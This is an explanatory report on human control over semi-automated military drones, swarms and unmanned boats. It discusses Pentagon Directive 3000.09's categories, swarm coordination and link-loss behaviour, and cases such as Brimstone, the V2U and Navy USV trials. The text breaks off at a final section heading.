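# Semi-automated military drones and swarms, and the place of human control in them

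## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean?

Military drones are aircraft, boats, submersibles and ground vehicles that operate without a crew aboard. With the simplest ones, a remote operator does everything by radio, including steering, watching the camera and firing any weapon. Many newer ones are partly automated. Software may hold the course, avoid obstacles, pick out vehicles in the video or guide the drone in the last seconds before impact, and people do the rest. A group of drones is a swarm when the vehicles coordinate with one another and a person commands them as a group.

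The division of work between software and people differs from one system to the next, and may change from day to day on the same drone. Soldiers, lawyers and campaigners describe this division in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding about it and acting. A person can be in the loop, on it or out of it. The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, has its own roughly parallel terms, which have the advantage of written definitions in *DoDD 3000.09* (2023). This policy on autonomy in weapons, usually called Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012.

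The definitions may soon change. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. That deadline fell in early September. As far as public reporting shows, no new text has appeared, so this report uses the 2023 wording.

### Moving is not attacking

A drone's movement can be highly automated while its weapons are not automated at all. An unmanned surface vessel (USV), a boat without a crew aboard, may plot its own course across a bay and avoid other ships while a person ashore looks through its camera and fires its gun. The reverse is also possible, with a person steering the boat by hand while software monitors the radar, picks a target and shoots. Only the hand-steered boat is an autonomous weapon, although the self-steering one looks more advanced.

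Real weapons mix the two sorts of automation. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) gives the example of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes). In earlier versions, a person chose the target and flew the drone nearly all the way, giving up control only for the final dive. Its terminal guidance, the software that steers a drone through the last part of its flight, could then keep chasing the target even if the data link failed.

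The Department of Defense directive excludes unarmed platforms, however well they navigate, so a supply boat that crosses an ocean by itself falls outside the policy. If the boat carries a gun, that exclusion no longer applies, and the boat's treatment under the policy depends on who chooses the gun's targets.

### The engagement steps and the three categories

An attack has four engagement steps, in which a person or machine searches an area, identifies what is there, selects a target and engages (attacks) it. People in the field also call this sequence the kill chain.

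Identifying a target is easily confused with selecting one. Software identifies a patrol boat when it draws a box around a shape on a screen and labels it "patrol boat". A person or a program selects that boat by deciding that it is the one to attack. The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement", and those two words distinguish selection from identification alone.

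Once activated, a semi-autonomous, or in-the-loop, weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups", and these must "have been selected by an operator". Its software may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, but the operator must still decide what to attack.

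The 2023 glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". The 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted when it came out, ended with "a human operator". Dropping "human" changes little, because the glossary also defines an operator as a person.

This class includes the on-the-loop type, which the directive calls an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system. It is designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon malfunctions, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

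The word "loop" appears in none of these definitions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, supplies the match between the two vocabularies and reserves "out of the loop" for weapons that work without a supervisor. Laid against the engagement steps, the three types look like this:

| | In the loop | On the loop | Out of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
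| Steers | Person or software | Person or software | Usually software |
| Searches | Person or software | Software | Software |
| Identifies | Person or software | Software | Software |
| Selects | Person | Software | Software |
| Engages | Person or software, after the person's choice | Software | Software |
| Can abort | Person before the attack; afterwards only if the weapon allows it | Person, while time and the link allow | Nobody is watching to do so |

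The row for selection separates "in the loop" from the other two columns, and the row for aborting separates those two from each other. The Congressional Research Service says the definitions depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that hunts for enemy radar transmitters and dives on them, is crude by today's standards, but Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous because no operator picks the particular radar. A new drone with excellent image recognition is semi-autonomous if a person has to choose each target.

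### Two results that surprise newcomers

After launch, a fire-and-forget missile guides itself to the target with its own sensor, without help from the crew. The directive still lists such missiles as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target before firing.

The listing even covers missiles that lock on after launch, whose sensor (the seeker) switches on only near the target. The person's choice of target is less direct here, because the missile will home in on any suitable object in the patch of sea or sky that its seeker can see, the "acquisition basket". The directive relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only the chosen target, so the crew fires when and where it expects no other ship to be near. If a ferry enters the basket, the missile may well hit it, but the missile would still be classed as a semi-autonomous weapon that had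 failed.

The directive's definition of autonomous weapons includes even those that an operator supervises and can override. The operator can stop an attack, but has not chosen the target and need not approve it. If the operator does nothing, the attack goes ahead.

Together, the two results conflict with the ordinary meaning of the terms. A person "in the loop" of a fire-and-forget missile may be unable to call it back, while a person only "on the loop" can interrupt an attack they never ordered.

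### One boat, three ways

For example, an unmanned boat with a radar, a camera and a machine gun might patrol outside a harbour, steering itself throughout. Its radar picks up a small craft two kilometres away, heading for the harbour mouth at 40 knots. At that speed, the craft will cover the distance in a little over a minute and a half. It may be full of explosives, or it may be a harbour pilot's launch that is late for a ship and has a broken transponder.

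Suppose first that the operator is in the loop. The software finds the craft, labels it and alerts the operator ashore, who sees live video with a box around the craft, along with its speed and course. The gun may already be pointing at the craft, but it does not fire until the operator selects that craft for attack. It therefore stays silent if the operator recognises the pilot's launch, but also if they are on the telephone or lose the radio link, in which case a real attacker would get through. After the operator gives the order, the software may time the shots and keep the gun on the target. The operator can still stop the attack after the first burst, but probably could not if the boat had launched a fire-and-forget missile instead.

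An operator on the loop does most of the work in advance, fixing the area and hours in which the boat may fire and switching on its defensive mode, and then watches. The screen shows the same video and the same box, now with a notice that the boat has selected the craft and will open fire in, say, ten seconds. To save the pilot's launch, the operator must see the notice, doubt the machine and press the stop button within those ten seconds, and the link must work. If a telephone call distracts the operator, the boat sinks the launch, whereas with the operator in the loop it would have held its fire. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking, makes doubt less likely. If the link fails and the boat goes on firing, it has in practice become an unsupervised weapon, whatever its designers called it.

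An operator who is out of the loop sets the area, the hours and a description of what to attack, such as any craft that enters the approach at more than 30 knots without identifying itself. They then switch the boat on and leave it, and may see nothing until it reports back. They can prevent mistakes only beforehand, by drawing the area tightly, warning harbour traffic or keeping the weapon switched off on a busy day. The pilot's launch fits the description, and no one is watching who might recognise it and stop the attack.

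In the last version, a person still decided where, when and against what kind of craft the boat could fire, but they did so before this particular craft came into view.

### Guns that defend ships

Navies have used supervised autonomy for decades. Phalanx, a radar-guided rapid-fire gun in US Navy service since 1980, is designed to destroy missiles and aircraft that get past a ship's other defences. In automatic mode, its own radar searches for contacts, its computer uses their speed and course to determine which ones threaten the ship, and the gun fires without waiting for approval. The crew decides when to use that mode and can order the gun to stop. The Dutch-designed Goalkeeper works on the same principle.

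The arrangement exists because a crew that had to select each target by hand would often be too late. A missile flying just above the sea at close to the speed of sound will arrive about a minute after it comes into view 20 kilometres away, and the gun can reach it only in the last few seconds.

The directive requires senior Pentagon officials to approve most autonomous weapons, but it exempts supervised ones that defend crewed ships and manned installations against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and supervised ones that protect deployed unmanned vessels. The exemption covers using these weapons against equipment, such as an incoming missile. The harbour boat in its supervised mode might also qualify, though the case is much weaker when its target is a speedboat with people in it.

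That difference limits what we can conclude about newer weapons from Phalanx. Very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship, just above the water, at the speed of a missile, but a harbor pilot's boat and an attacking speedboat can look alike until the last moment.

### What critics say about the categories

Just Security writes that people "routinely" confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, and that contractors describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The complaint is fair, and even careful guides are inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service contrasts supervised weapons with autonomous ones, but the directive's own glossary classes supervised weapons as autonomous. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, states that nobody has yet fielded a completely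 autonomous drone, but says some pages later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

Some of the confusion comes from weapons that can do more than their users let them. Altius, a family of drones from the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort, which would put the operator in the loop. The Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, may instead have had less human control than its manufacturer says. The manufacturer says that a human operator performs its strikes, but a 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts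 concluded that it had acted autonomously there, which the manufacturer disputes.

The directive's wording adds to the difficulty. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to" attack only what an operator has selected. Because the first definition depends on the weapon's capacity and the second on plans and orders, a drone like Altius could meet both. The Department of Defense deals with part of this problem by treating a weapon that has both modes as autonomous when deciding which projects need senior approval. But an enemy or a weapons inspector who sees only the drone cannot tell which mode its crew will use.

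The phrase "specific target group" is harder to interpret. An operator may select a group instead of a single target, and the software may then attack its members one after another. The Just Security article raises the question of how closely connected the members must be, and suggests that broad descriptions such as "any armoured vehicle" would probably not qualify. The directive is clearer on this point than the article allows. It explicitly states that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank or aircraft, is not a specific target group, but that a particular formation of tanks or a particular flotilla is.

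The article's best example still holds after this correction. Reconnaissance aircraft spot a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a drone swarm to strike it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that seem to belong to the old formation. The formation the commander selected no longer exists, so the software would have to judge which tanks had been part of it, which is very close to selecting targets. It is also unclear how far the commander who approved the strike would answer for it if the drones hit the wrong vehicles.

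The directive also requires weapons to complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to break off or ask the operator again. If the commander had set a time limit and it had run out before the swarm found the tanks, the swarm would have to turn back or contact the operator. But the directive itself sets no time limit, so whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous might depend on how strict a limit the commander sets.

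CSIS approves of the Pentagon's definition being "functional, not physical", but objects that people still apply it to the drone or the missile and overlook the software that commands them. Imagine five patrol boats outside the harbour and a program ashore that decides which boat attacks which craft. The program selects the targets without a person choosing them, and the boats only carry out its orders. CSIS would therefore extend the definition to any software that can select targets and direct weapons against them.

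The directive's current text may already cover this case. A semi-autonomous weapon needs a target selected by a human operator, and the program ashore is not a person, so the five boats cannot be semi-autonomous. Whether they are autonomous depends on whether the "weapon system" is the single boat or the boats together with the program that commands them. The directive's definitions of autonomy do not settle this.

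## How do drones in a swarm coordinate, and what do they do when the radio link fails?

There are four common ways to run a swarm. One is central control, as when a program ashore tells each of five patrol boats which craft to attack. In the other three, the vehicles follow a leader, negotiate how to share the work, or obey a few local rules without an overall plan. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, arranged much the same four designs from most to least centralised. Engineers often combine them, so drones might follow a leader to the search area and then negotiate which drone searches which part.

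Most swarms depend on radio links both between the operator and the vehicles and among the vehicles. Either kind of link can fail while the other still works, and the four designs handle this very differently.

### Central control and leaders

Under central control, every vehicle sends its position, fuel state and sensor readings to one computer, which works out a plan and sends each vehicle its own instructions. The computer may be ashore or aboard one of the vehicles. The operator specifies the goal and, if time allows, can review the whole plan before approving it. The plan can be very good because all the information is in one place, but Scharre points out that sending data to and from the computer takes a lot of radio capacity.

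When an ordinary vehicle is lost, the computer gives its job to another, but coordination stops if the computer itself is lost. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes how another vehicle can then take over by a rule fixed beforehand, such as choosing the one with the lowest tail number or the highest altitude. This works only if the chosen vehicle has the equipment for the job. A vehicle that loses its own link to the computer has only its last instructions to go on.

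In a leader-follower swarm, the lead vehicle transmits its position, speed and heading, and each follower keeps a set distance and bearing from it. The operator plans a route for the leader and chooses a formation for the rest. The swarm can close the gap left by a lost follower, but losing the leader is much worse unless another vehicle takes over. If the leader runs onto a sandbank, the followers may run aground too.

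A leader can also assign tasks, and a big group can have several leaders, each with its own squad. The group then depends less on any one vehicle, but orders take longer to pass down the levels, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the arrangement therefore suits small groups best. In 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt presented a large combat drone meant to direct up to ten small ones, with leadership passing between drones when necessary. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* found no public evidence that Kronshtadt's swarm reached the battlefield.

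### Negotiated task-sharing

Vehicles can also divide the work without a central controller. Software on each vehicle estimates how much time or fuel it would need for each job and sends the estimates to the others as bids. The vehicle with the best bid gets the job.

Suppose that three boats must inspect three unidentified contacts, and that the travel times in minutes are these:

| | Contact 1 | Contact 2 | Contact 3 |
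|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Boat A | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Boat B | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Boat C | 8 | 3 | 10 |

The operator has marked the contacts on a chart and asked for one boat to visit each, with as little total travel as possible. The simplest rule assigns the shortest trip first. Boat C wins contact 2 with a bid of 3 minutes, and boat A then wins contact 1 with a bid of 4. Boat B is left with contact 3, which is 12 minutes away, for a total of 19 minutes.

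There are six ways to match three boats with three contacts. The one with the lowest total travel time, 17 minutes, sends A to contact 3, B to contact 1 and C to contact 2 (9 + 5 + 3). Boat A's trip becomes five minutes longer, but boat B's becomes seven minutes shorter, and the last contact is reached after 9 minutes instead of 12. The shortest-first rule misses this plan because it assigns A's job regardless of how long a trip that leaves for B. A second round of bargaining, in which two boats swap jobs whenever that lowers the total, would find it.

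A computer can check six combinations instantly, but the problem gets much harder when there are many vehicles and each needs a list of jobs in a sensible order. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) describes this problem as NP-hard, which means that no known method can be relied on to find the best plan quickly as the problem grows. Designers therefore often settle for a good plan. The paper studies the consensus-based bundle algorithm, in which each vehicle bids for a bundle of jobs and then compares bids with its neighbours until they agree on the winners. The vehicles can start with different information about the situation and still avoid assigning two of them to the same job.

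That result requires a connected network, in which any vehicle can reach any other, by relay if necessary. If the radios failed before the bidding and each boat went to the nearest contact, A and B would both go to contact 1, C would go to contact 2, and nobody would inspect contact 3. If the radios failed after the boats had agreed, they could still carry out the 17-minute plan. A boat that goes silent on the way is harder to deal with. If A has sunk, the others should reopen the bidding for contact 3, but if a jammer has only cut A off, they would be sending a second boat unnecessarily.

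### When the shared task is an attack

In the example, the operator set the goal but did not decide which boat went where. This hardly matters for an inspection, but how much it matters in an attack depends on what the operator decided beforehand.

If the operator has looked at all three contacts and ordered the boats to sink them, the boats are still semi-autonomous weapons, because the software only assigns them to targets that a person has selected. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe the same division of labour, in which a person chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to attack it, while software picks which unit strikes, based on factors such as distance and payload.

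Even so, how the software matches boats to contacts can affect who gets hurt. If boat B carries a much larger warhead than boat A, and contact 1 is lying next to a ferry pier, sending B may endanger people whom an attack by A would not. If one boat is lost and the other two can make only one attack each, the software's plan also determines which contact escapes. The attack on contact 3 comes nine minutes after the order, and in that time its crew might surrender or another vessel might come alongside. To account for these possibilities, an operator would need to approve the pairings as well as the list of targets, and check again before the last attack.

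If the order is instead to sink any hostile boat in the bay, the software has to find the contacts and decide which ones are hostile. It therefore selects the targets, which makes the drone boats autonomous weapons. They may still bid exactly as before, so someone who intercepted every message about travel times could not tell the two cases apart. The difference is whether a person or the software drew up the target list before the bidding began.

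### Local rules and group movement

Drones can move as a group without a leader or a plan, as starlings do, if each one follows a few rules about its neighbours, such as keeping a minimum distance, matching their speed and heading, and staying with the group. The group's movement emerges from these many small adjustments. The drones may not need radio messages, since a camera can show each one where its neighbours are.

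The operator specifies the rules, the area or a general aim. Scharre suggests that an operator might also place simulated scents on a shared map to attract the vehicles to targets and repel them from threats, much as insects leave chemical trails. Losing one vehicle barely affects such a group. The vehicles do not send messages to stay in formation, so an enemy cannot break up the formation by jamming.

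Swarm operators give up foresight, because even engineers who know exactly how each robot works may be unable to predict what a hundred of them will do together. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for predicting group behaviour from individual rules. Changing the group's aim can also be difficult if the vehicles cannot receive the operator's commands.

In their comparison, no control design was best at everything. Central control was more predictable and easier to influence, while decentralised control was faster and kept working after losses. These rankings are their judgements, not measurements, and assume that everything else is equal. They do fit the boat example, where an operator could inspect a central plan before any boat moved but would have much less to inspect if the boats only had rules about their neighbours.

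### Many drones are not always a swarm

Large numbers of drones can look as if they are coordinating with each other when they are not. Intel flew 1,218 drones in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics, but Ekelhof and Persi Paoli say that the drones had no part in the decisions. They argue that the show may not count as true swarming if every drone follows a path that a choreographer drew beforehand. Experts also disagree on the minimum size of a swarm. Some would accept two vehicles, and others want at least 40.

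A more useful test is whether the remaining vehicles change what they do when one is removed. In a swarm, another vehicle fills the gap or takes over the job. A choreographed show is left with a gap, and so is a group of a hundred attack drones that a hundred operators launch at the same moment. Such a group may overwhelm the defenders, as a swarm may, but it doesn't adjust by itself as it loses drones.

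### Brimstone

Britain's Brimstone shows how little coordination a group attack needs. This anti-tank missile, made by the European company MBDA, entered service more than 20 years ago, and aircraft can fire it in salvos. The first missile attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist article that The Straits Times reprinted in 2026. According to the trade publication Army Technology, the launch system can assign each missile a number in a sequence of valid targets, and software in the missiles makes it less likely that two will hit the same one.

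Neither method requires the missiles to communicate with each other, so under a strict definition such a salvo is not a swarm. Each missile gets its assignment before launch and does not need a signal if another fails.

MBDA tried the idea at sea in May 2013, firing three Brimstones at five boats that stood in for a formation of fast attack craft. According to the company's account in Army Recognition's *MBDA’s BRIMSTONE Simultaneously Destroys Multiple Attack Craft In Salvo Firing* (2013), a single button push launched the attack and nobody had to designate the boats individually. The three missiles hit three different targets. But AINonline's *Brimstone Sea Spear Strikes Surface Targets In Salvo Test* (2013) reports that four of the five boats were moored and one was moving. The trial showed that the missiles could divide targets among themselves on a test range, but it did not test whether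 they could tell attackers from fishing boats in a crowded strait.

How much the crew decides depends on the missile's mode. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) lists a laser-guided mode, a combined laser and radar mode, and a fire-and-forget mode for attacking several targets at once. In the laser-guided mode, a person points a laser at the target and the missile homes in on the reflection. MBDA added the laser in 2008 to put "a man in the loop" and better protect civilians, according to *MBDA Missile Could Counter Swarm Boats* (2012). The original radar missile was built for use against tank formations, where fewer civilians were likely to be nearby.

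Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile* quotes a Royal Air Force description that distinguishes direct mode from indirect mode. In direct mode, the pilot selects the target through a sight. In indirect mode, the crew launches the missile while the targets are still out of view, and the missile's radar finds them later. If reconnaissance has just reported a particular tank column, the crew has arguably selected that column. If the crew knows only that there may be tanks in a valley, the missile's software selects the tank. The same missile with the same settings could therefore be semi-autonomous on one flight and autonomous on the next.

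### The V2U and its coloured wings

Russia's V2U is a loitering munition that has flown against Ukraine in groups of up to about seven. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, and according to the Straits Times article, the colours set the order of attack. A red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone's camera shows that the red one has missed, the orange drone takes over the red one's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn, and those behind may follow it.

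Only one article supports the claim that the drones attack in a set order. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) says instead that the colours help the drones recognise one another and stay in formation, citing Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist who has inspected recovered V2Us. Ukraine's military intelligence service did not say whether the drones could swarm. CSIS also thinks the markings may help the drones identify each other, but calls this an inference. It therefore seems plausible that the drones fly in formation by sight.

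It is also hard to establish who selects the V2U's targets. Ukrainian intelligence says that the software can search for and select them by itself. CSIS adds that V2Us recovered in October and November 2025 had no means of communicating with an operator. That would rule out human approval or abort after launch, but it does not prove that the software chose the target, since a person could have entered one beforehand. The missing link, the onboard image recognition and the way the drones behaved are together stronger evidence that the software chose.

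The best-known incident dates from May 2025, when Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had attacked vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a market in Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region, after forming a circle overhead. CSIS interprets this as drones leaving their planned mission and choosing the targets themselves. But CSIS also says that V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, and Long War Journal says that an operator could fly the drone manually over a mobile network. An operator may therefore have had some part in the May attack. Long War Journal suggests that, if the software did choose the targets, either it could not tell civilian vehicles from military ones or Russia had programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because Ukrainian troops often use them.

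### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to carry the pilot's commands and return live video. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise. Hills and buildings can also block them, especially as the drone descends towards its target, when the pilot most needs the video.

A drone can be connected to its pilot by a long fibre-optic cable instead of radio. The pilot keeps full control, but CSIS notes that the cable adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. Software can also take over more of the pilot's work. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a June 2025 study by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, reports that Russia and Ukraine had been focusing more on machine vision, software that interprets camera images, since at least mid-2023.

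The longer a drone must fly without contact, the more its software must do. If contact is likely to fail only in the last few seconds, the software only has to keep the drone pointed at a target the pilot has already chosen. If contact may fail for the whole flight, the drone must also navigate without the pilot, and perhaps without satellite signals. If nobody knows where the target will be when the drone arrives, the designer will be tempted to let the software select one.

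Jamming also pushes designers away from plans that an operator can review and towards local rules whose results are harder to predict. It can cut off a central computer or interrupt an auction, but it does not stop drones from watching one another. Designers can remove the radio link altogether so that the enemy has nothing to jam, but the operator then cannot call off the attack.

### Terminal guidance

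Terminal guidance lets a drone continue its attack despite jamming near the target, while a human operator still chooses the target. Russia uses the Molniya, a cheap attack drone with this capability, in large numbers. The operator steers the drone, searches through its camera, identifies an object and locks on to it. Software then follows the object in the video and corrects the drone's course, so the attack continues even if the signal disappears.

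The software follows contrast and movement and does not classify the object as a tank or a truck, according to CSIS. The operator's choice of target therefore holds only while the software tracks the right object. If smoke covers a truck and a bus emerges, the drone might follow the bus, and the software could not detect the error because it has no category for buses. An operator who still had a link might notice the error and turn the drone away.

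CSIS reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025 and says all mass-produced Molniyas have basic software of this kind. On those figures, automation that leaves target selection to a person is already routine. The V2U may not be rare either. Beskrestnov estimated in mid-May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day, or 900 to 1,500 a month if that rate had continued. But at that time the V2U could still have a human pilot.

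Laid against the engagement steps, these weapons divide the work as follows:

| | Brimstone, laser mode | Brimstone, indirect mode | Molniya, signal lost after lock-on | V2U without a link, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steers | Software, towards the laser spot | Software | Operator, then software | Software |
| Searches | Person | Software, within set limits | Operator | Software |
| Identifies | Person | Software | Operator | Software |
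| Selects | Person | Crew or software, depending on what the crew knows | Operator | Software |
| Engages | Software, after a person fires | Software, after a person fires | Software | Software |
| Can abort | Person, in principle, by moving the laser away | Probably nobody after launch | Nobody | Nobody |

### Four choices when contact is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone will do when it loses contact with its operator. Broadly, it can return, loiter, finish an approved task or choose a new target.

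Drones that carry cameras commonly return when the link fails. The manual from Skydio, an American manufacturer, describes a typical sequence. If the drone is carrying out an automated task, it continues for a period the operator has set while trying to reconnect. If a person was flying it by hand, it stops and hovers. When the time runs out, the drone starts back. Such procedures can fail. Mark's *What Happens When a Drone Loses Its Way?* describes a US Army Shadow that did not come home as programmed. Many attack drones are built for a one-way trip, so they may not be able to return.

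Loitering means waiting at a safe place until the link comes back or the fuel runs low. Like returning, it keeps a person involved in the decision to attack, as long as the weapon stays off. A drone that circles with its weapon on, searching for a target, is an autonomous weapon even if this is called loitering in its manual.

Finishing an approved task after losing contact is harder to judge, because it depends on what the operator approved. If the operator approved an attack on a particular truck, the operator selected the target, and losing contact removes only the chance to abort. That chance still matters, because an ambulance may have stopped beside the truck. If the operator approved the destruction of any armoured vehicle in a valley, the software would have selected the target even if the link had held.

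Only the fourth choice lets the drone select a target that the operator would otherwise have selected. If the truck that the operator chose has driven off, the drone might look for another truck and attack that instead. The link failure has then turned a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, possibly without the operator knowing. Pentagon policy forbids semi-autonomous weapons from switching targets this way, as a later section explains.

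In a swarm, sending a replacement drone is easily confused with choosing a new target. If one drone is shot down on its way to an approved truck, another can take over, as Auterion's Nemyx software reportedly allows, and the operator's selection still stands. If the truck has already been destroyed, the spare drone needs another target from the operator's list. When the list is empty, the drone should return, loiter or come down somewhere harmless, because if it attacked anything else, the software would be choosing the target instead of the operator.

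### Limits on area, time and target type

When an operator cannot supervise an attack, limits set beforehand provide some control. According to a 2006 briefing to the Precision Strike Association, the Brimstone missile's settings were to include a target position, the points at which it starts and stops searching, and self-destruction. Army Technology explains that such settings let a missile fly over friendly troops before it starts to search, stop searching beyond a set area, and reject any target outside that area.

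Swarms need limits of this kind because nobody can plan every drone's path. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 small drones, planners wanted a flight plan for each one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that, because the drones worked out their own paths in flight, the planners had to think instead in terms of a block of airspace that the whole group must not leave.

A time limit also restricts the area a drone can reach. A drone that flies at 60 kilometres an hour and searches for ten minutes can get ten kilometres from its starting point, so it can reach any point in an area of about 314 square kilometres. If it may search for only two minutes, that area shrinks to about 13 square kilometres, one twenty-fifth as much. A shorter search also leaves less time for a bus or a group of refugees to enter the area after the operator last checked it.

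These limits are not equally reliable. A drone must know its position to stay inside a set area, and jamming can disrupt satellite navigation as well as the operator's link. A time limit requires only a working clock. A limit on target type depends on how distinctive the target is. Radar can identify tanks fairly well in open country, but both armies in Ukraine also use civilian vehicles. Software that accepts any "vehicle" as a target would therefore accept a volunteer's van, while a narrower description might miss an army pick-up.

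## What can drone boats do without a crew, and who decides when they attack?

The US Navy has tried something very like the imaginary harbour patrol boats in the earlier examples. In August 2014, on the James River in Virginia, as many as 13 small Navy boats escorted a larger ship. Software steered some of them, and people steered the others by remote control. When a mock enemy vessel appeared, several escorts left the ship and surrounded the vessel.

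The boats were ordinary Navy craft fitted with a control kit called CARACaS (Control Architecture for Robotic Agent Command and Sensing), which the Office of Naval Research had based partly on NASA's software for its Mars rovers. The kit combined data from the boats' sensors and planned a route for each boat. It did not decide whether to shoot. The Navy said a sailor would have to decide that, and the boats did not fire on the intruder. The Navy was concerned about attacks like the one in Aden in 2000, when a small boat full of explosives blew up beside the destroyer USS Cole and killed 17 sailors.

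In a second trial in 2016, four boats patrolled part of the lower Chesapeake Bay. When an unknown vessel entered the area, the boats' software chose one of them to approach and follow it while the others kept patrolling, much like the negotiated task-sharing described above. Software also classified the vessel from camera images and reported to a human supervisor. The boats therefore did more of the searching and identifying than in 2014, but people still decided whether to attack. Because the Navy supplied the intruders, neither trial could show how often the software would mistake a harmless vessel such as a harbour pilot's launch for an attacker.

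### "Unmanned" ships with sailors aboard

A small drone boat can stay close to its base, but an uncrewed ship that crosses an ocean has to run for weeks without an engineer aboard. Partly for that reason, the Navy's first large "unmanned" ships often had people on them.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed Sea Hunter, a 40-metre vessel with three hulls, to follow submarines. It was launched in 2016. On a voyage from San Diego to Hawaii and back that ended in early 2019, it sailed mostly with nobody aboard, although people from an escort vessel briefly boarded it to check the machinery.

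The Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord project then produced four larger ships at a cost of about $370 million over three years, according to a Navy official quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). Two of them, Ranger and Nomad, each sailed more than 4,000 nautical miles from the Gulf of Mexico to California. Software did nearly all the steering, but a small crew was aboard and took over in the Panama Canal. A voyage like that can be a fair test of navigation software, but it is a much weaker test of whether the engines can do without a crew, because the crew is there to fix them.

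Congress has since insisted on ships that need no crew. In July 2025 the Navy still wanted bunks for eight people in a new vessel, though as a feature of the lowest priority. The defence act of December 2025 barred the Navy from ordering the first version of that vessel until the Navy Secretary certified that it had been designed as unmanned from the start. The act also requires builders of medium and large USVs to run the propulsion and electrical systems for 720 hours (30 days) without maintenance or repair, though they may do this on land.

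DARPA's Defiant goes furthest in this direction. Its designers left out bunks, corridors and everything else a crew would need, which also freed them to shape the hull differently. DARPA christened the 55-metre ship in August 2025, and the Navy planned to take it over in fiscal year 2026. The project aimed to show that a ship could work without people for long periods, not that it could choose targets.

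### How a boat avoids a collision

A boat that steers itself has to follow the same traffic rules as every other vessel, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, or COLREGs. Its software first has to detect what is around the boat. Radar and cameras supply positions, and many ships also broadcast their position and course by transponder. The software uses this data to estimate where each vessel is going and how close it will come.

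Next, the software works out which rule applies. If two motor vessels meet head-on, both turn to the right. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one ahead. When two motor vessels cross, the one with the other on its right must give way, and the other holds its course and speed to stay predictable.

Suppose an unmanned boat is heading north at 20 knots. A freighter four nautical miles ahead and four to the right is heading west at the same speed. In 12 minutes both will have covered four miles and reached the same point. The freighter is on the boat's right, so the boat must give way. If it turns 45 degrees to the right at once, it will pass behind the freighter, coming no closer than about 2.2 nautical miles. The software then keeps checking, since the freighter may turn as well.

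A motor vessel normally has to keep clear of sailing boats, boats that are fishing and ships that cannot manoeuvre properly, so a drone boat's software must tell these apart. In fog, when vessels cannot see each other, neither has the right to hold its course. If a vessel that should give way does nothing, the other must eventually act, so the software must also judge how long to wait. In its 2025 requirements, which the Congressional Research Service prints in full, the Navy asks for a vessel that can do all this by itself, including at night or in fog, and without transmitting by radio or radar.

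None of this determines whom the boat may attack. The collision rules sort vessels by what they are doing and how well they can manoeuvre, not by whether they are friendly or hostile, so the boat would make the same turn for an enemy patrol boat as for a ferry on the same course. The decision to attack depends on who is aboard the other vessel and what they intend, which the rules don't cover. Navigation errors are also easier to correct than mistaken attacks. A boat that mistakes a buoy for a trawler makes an unnecessary turn and can correct it a minute later.

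The same camera and radar may serve both purposes, and a boat that rams its target has to stop avoiding it at some point. This overlap matters when a boat loses contact with its control station, because the Navy's requirements say a vessel should then be able to "safely continue the mission". That is sensible for a surveillance ship, but for an armed one it leaves open whether the mission includes an attack that nobody can call off any longer. The requirements also contain no rule on who authorises firing.

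### Hundreds of small boats

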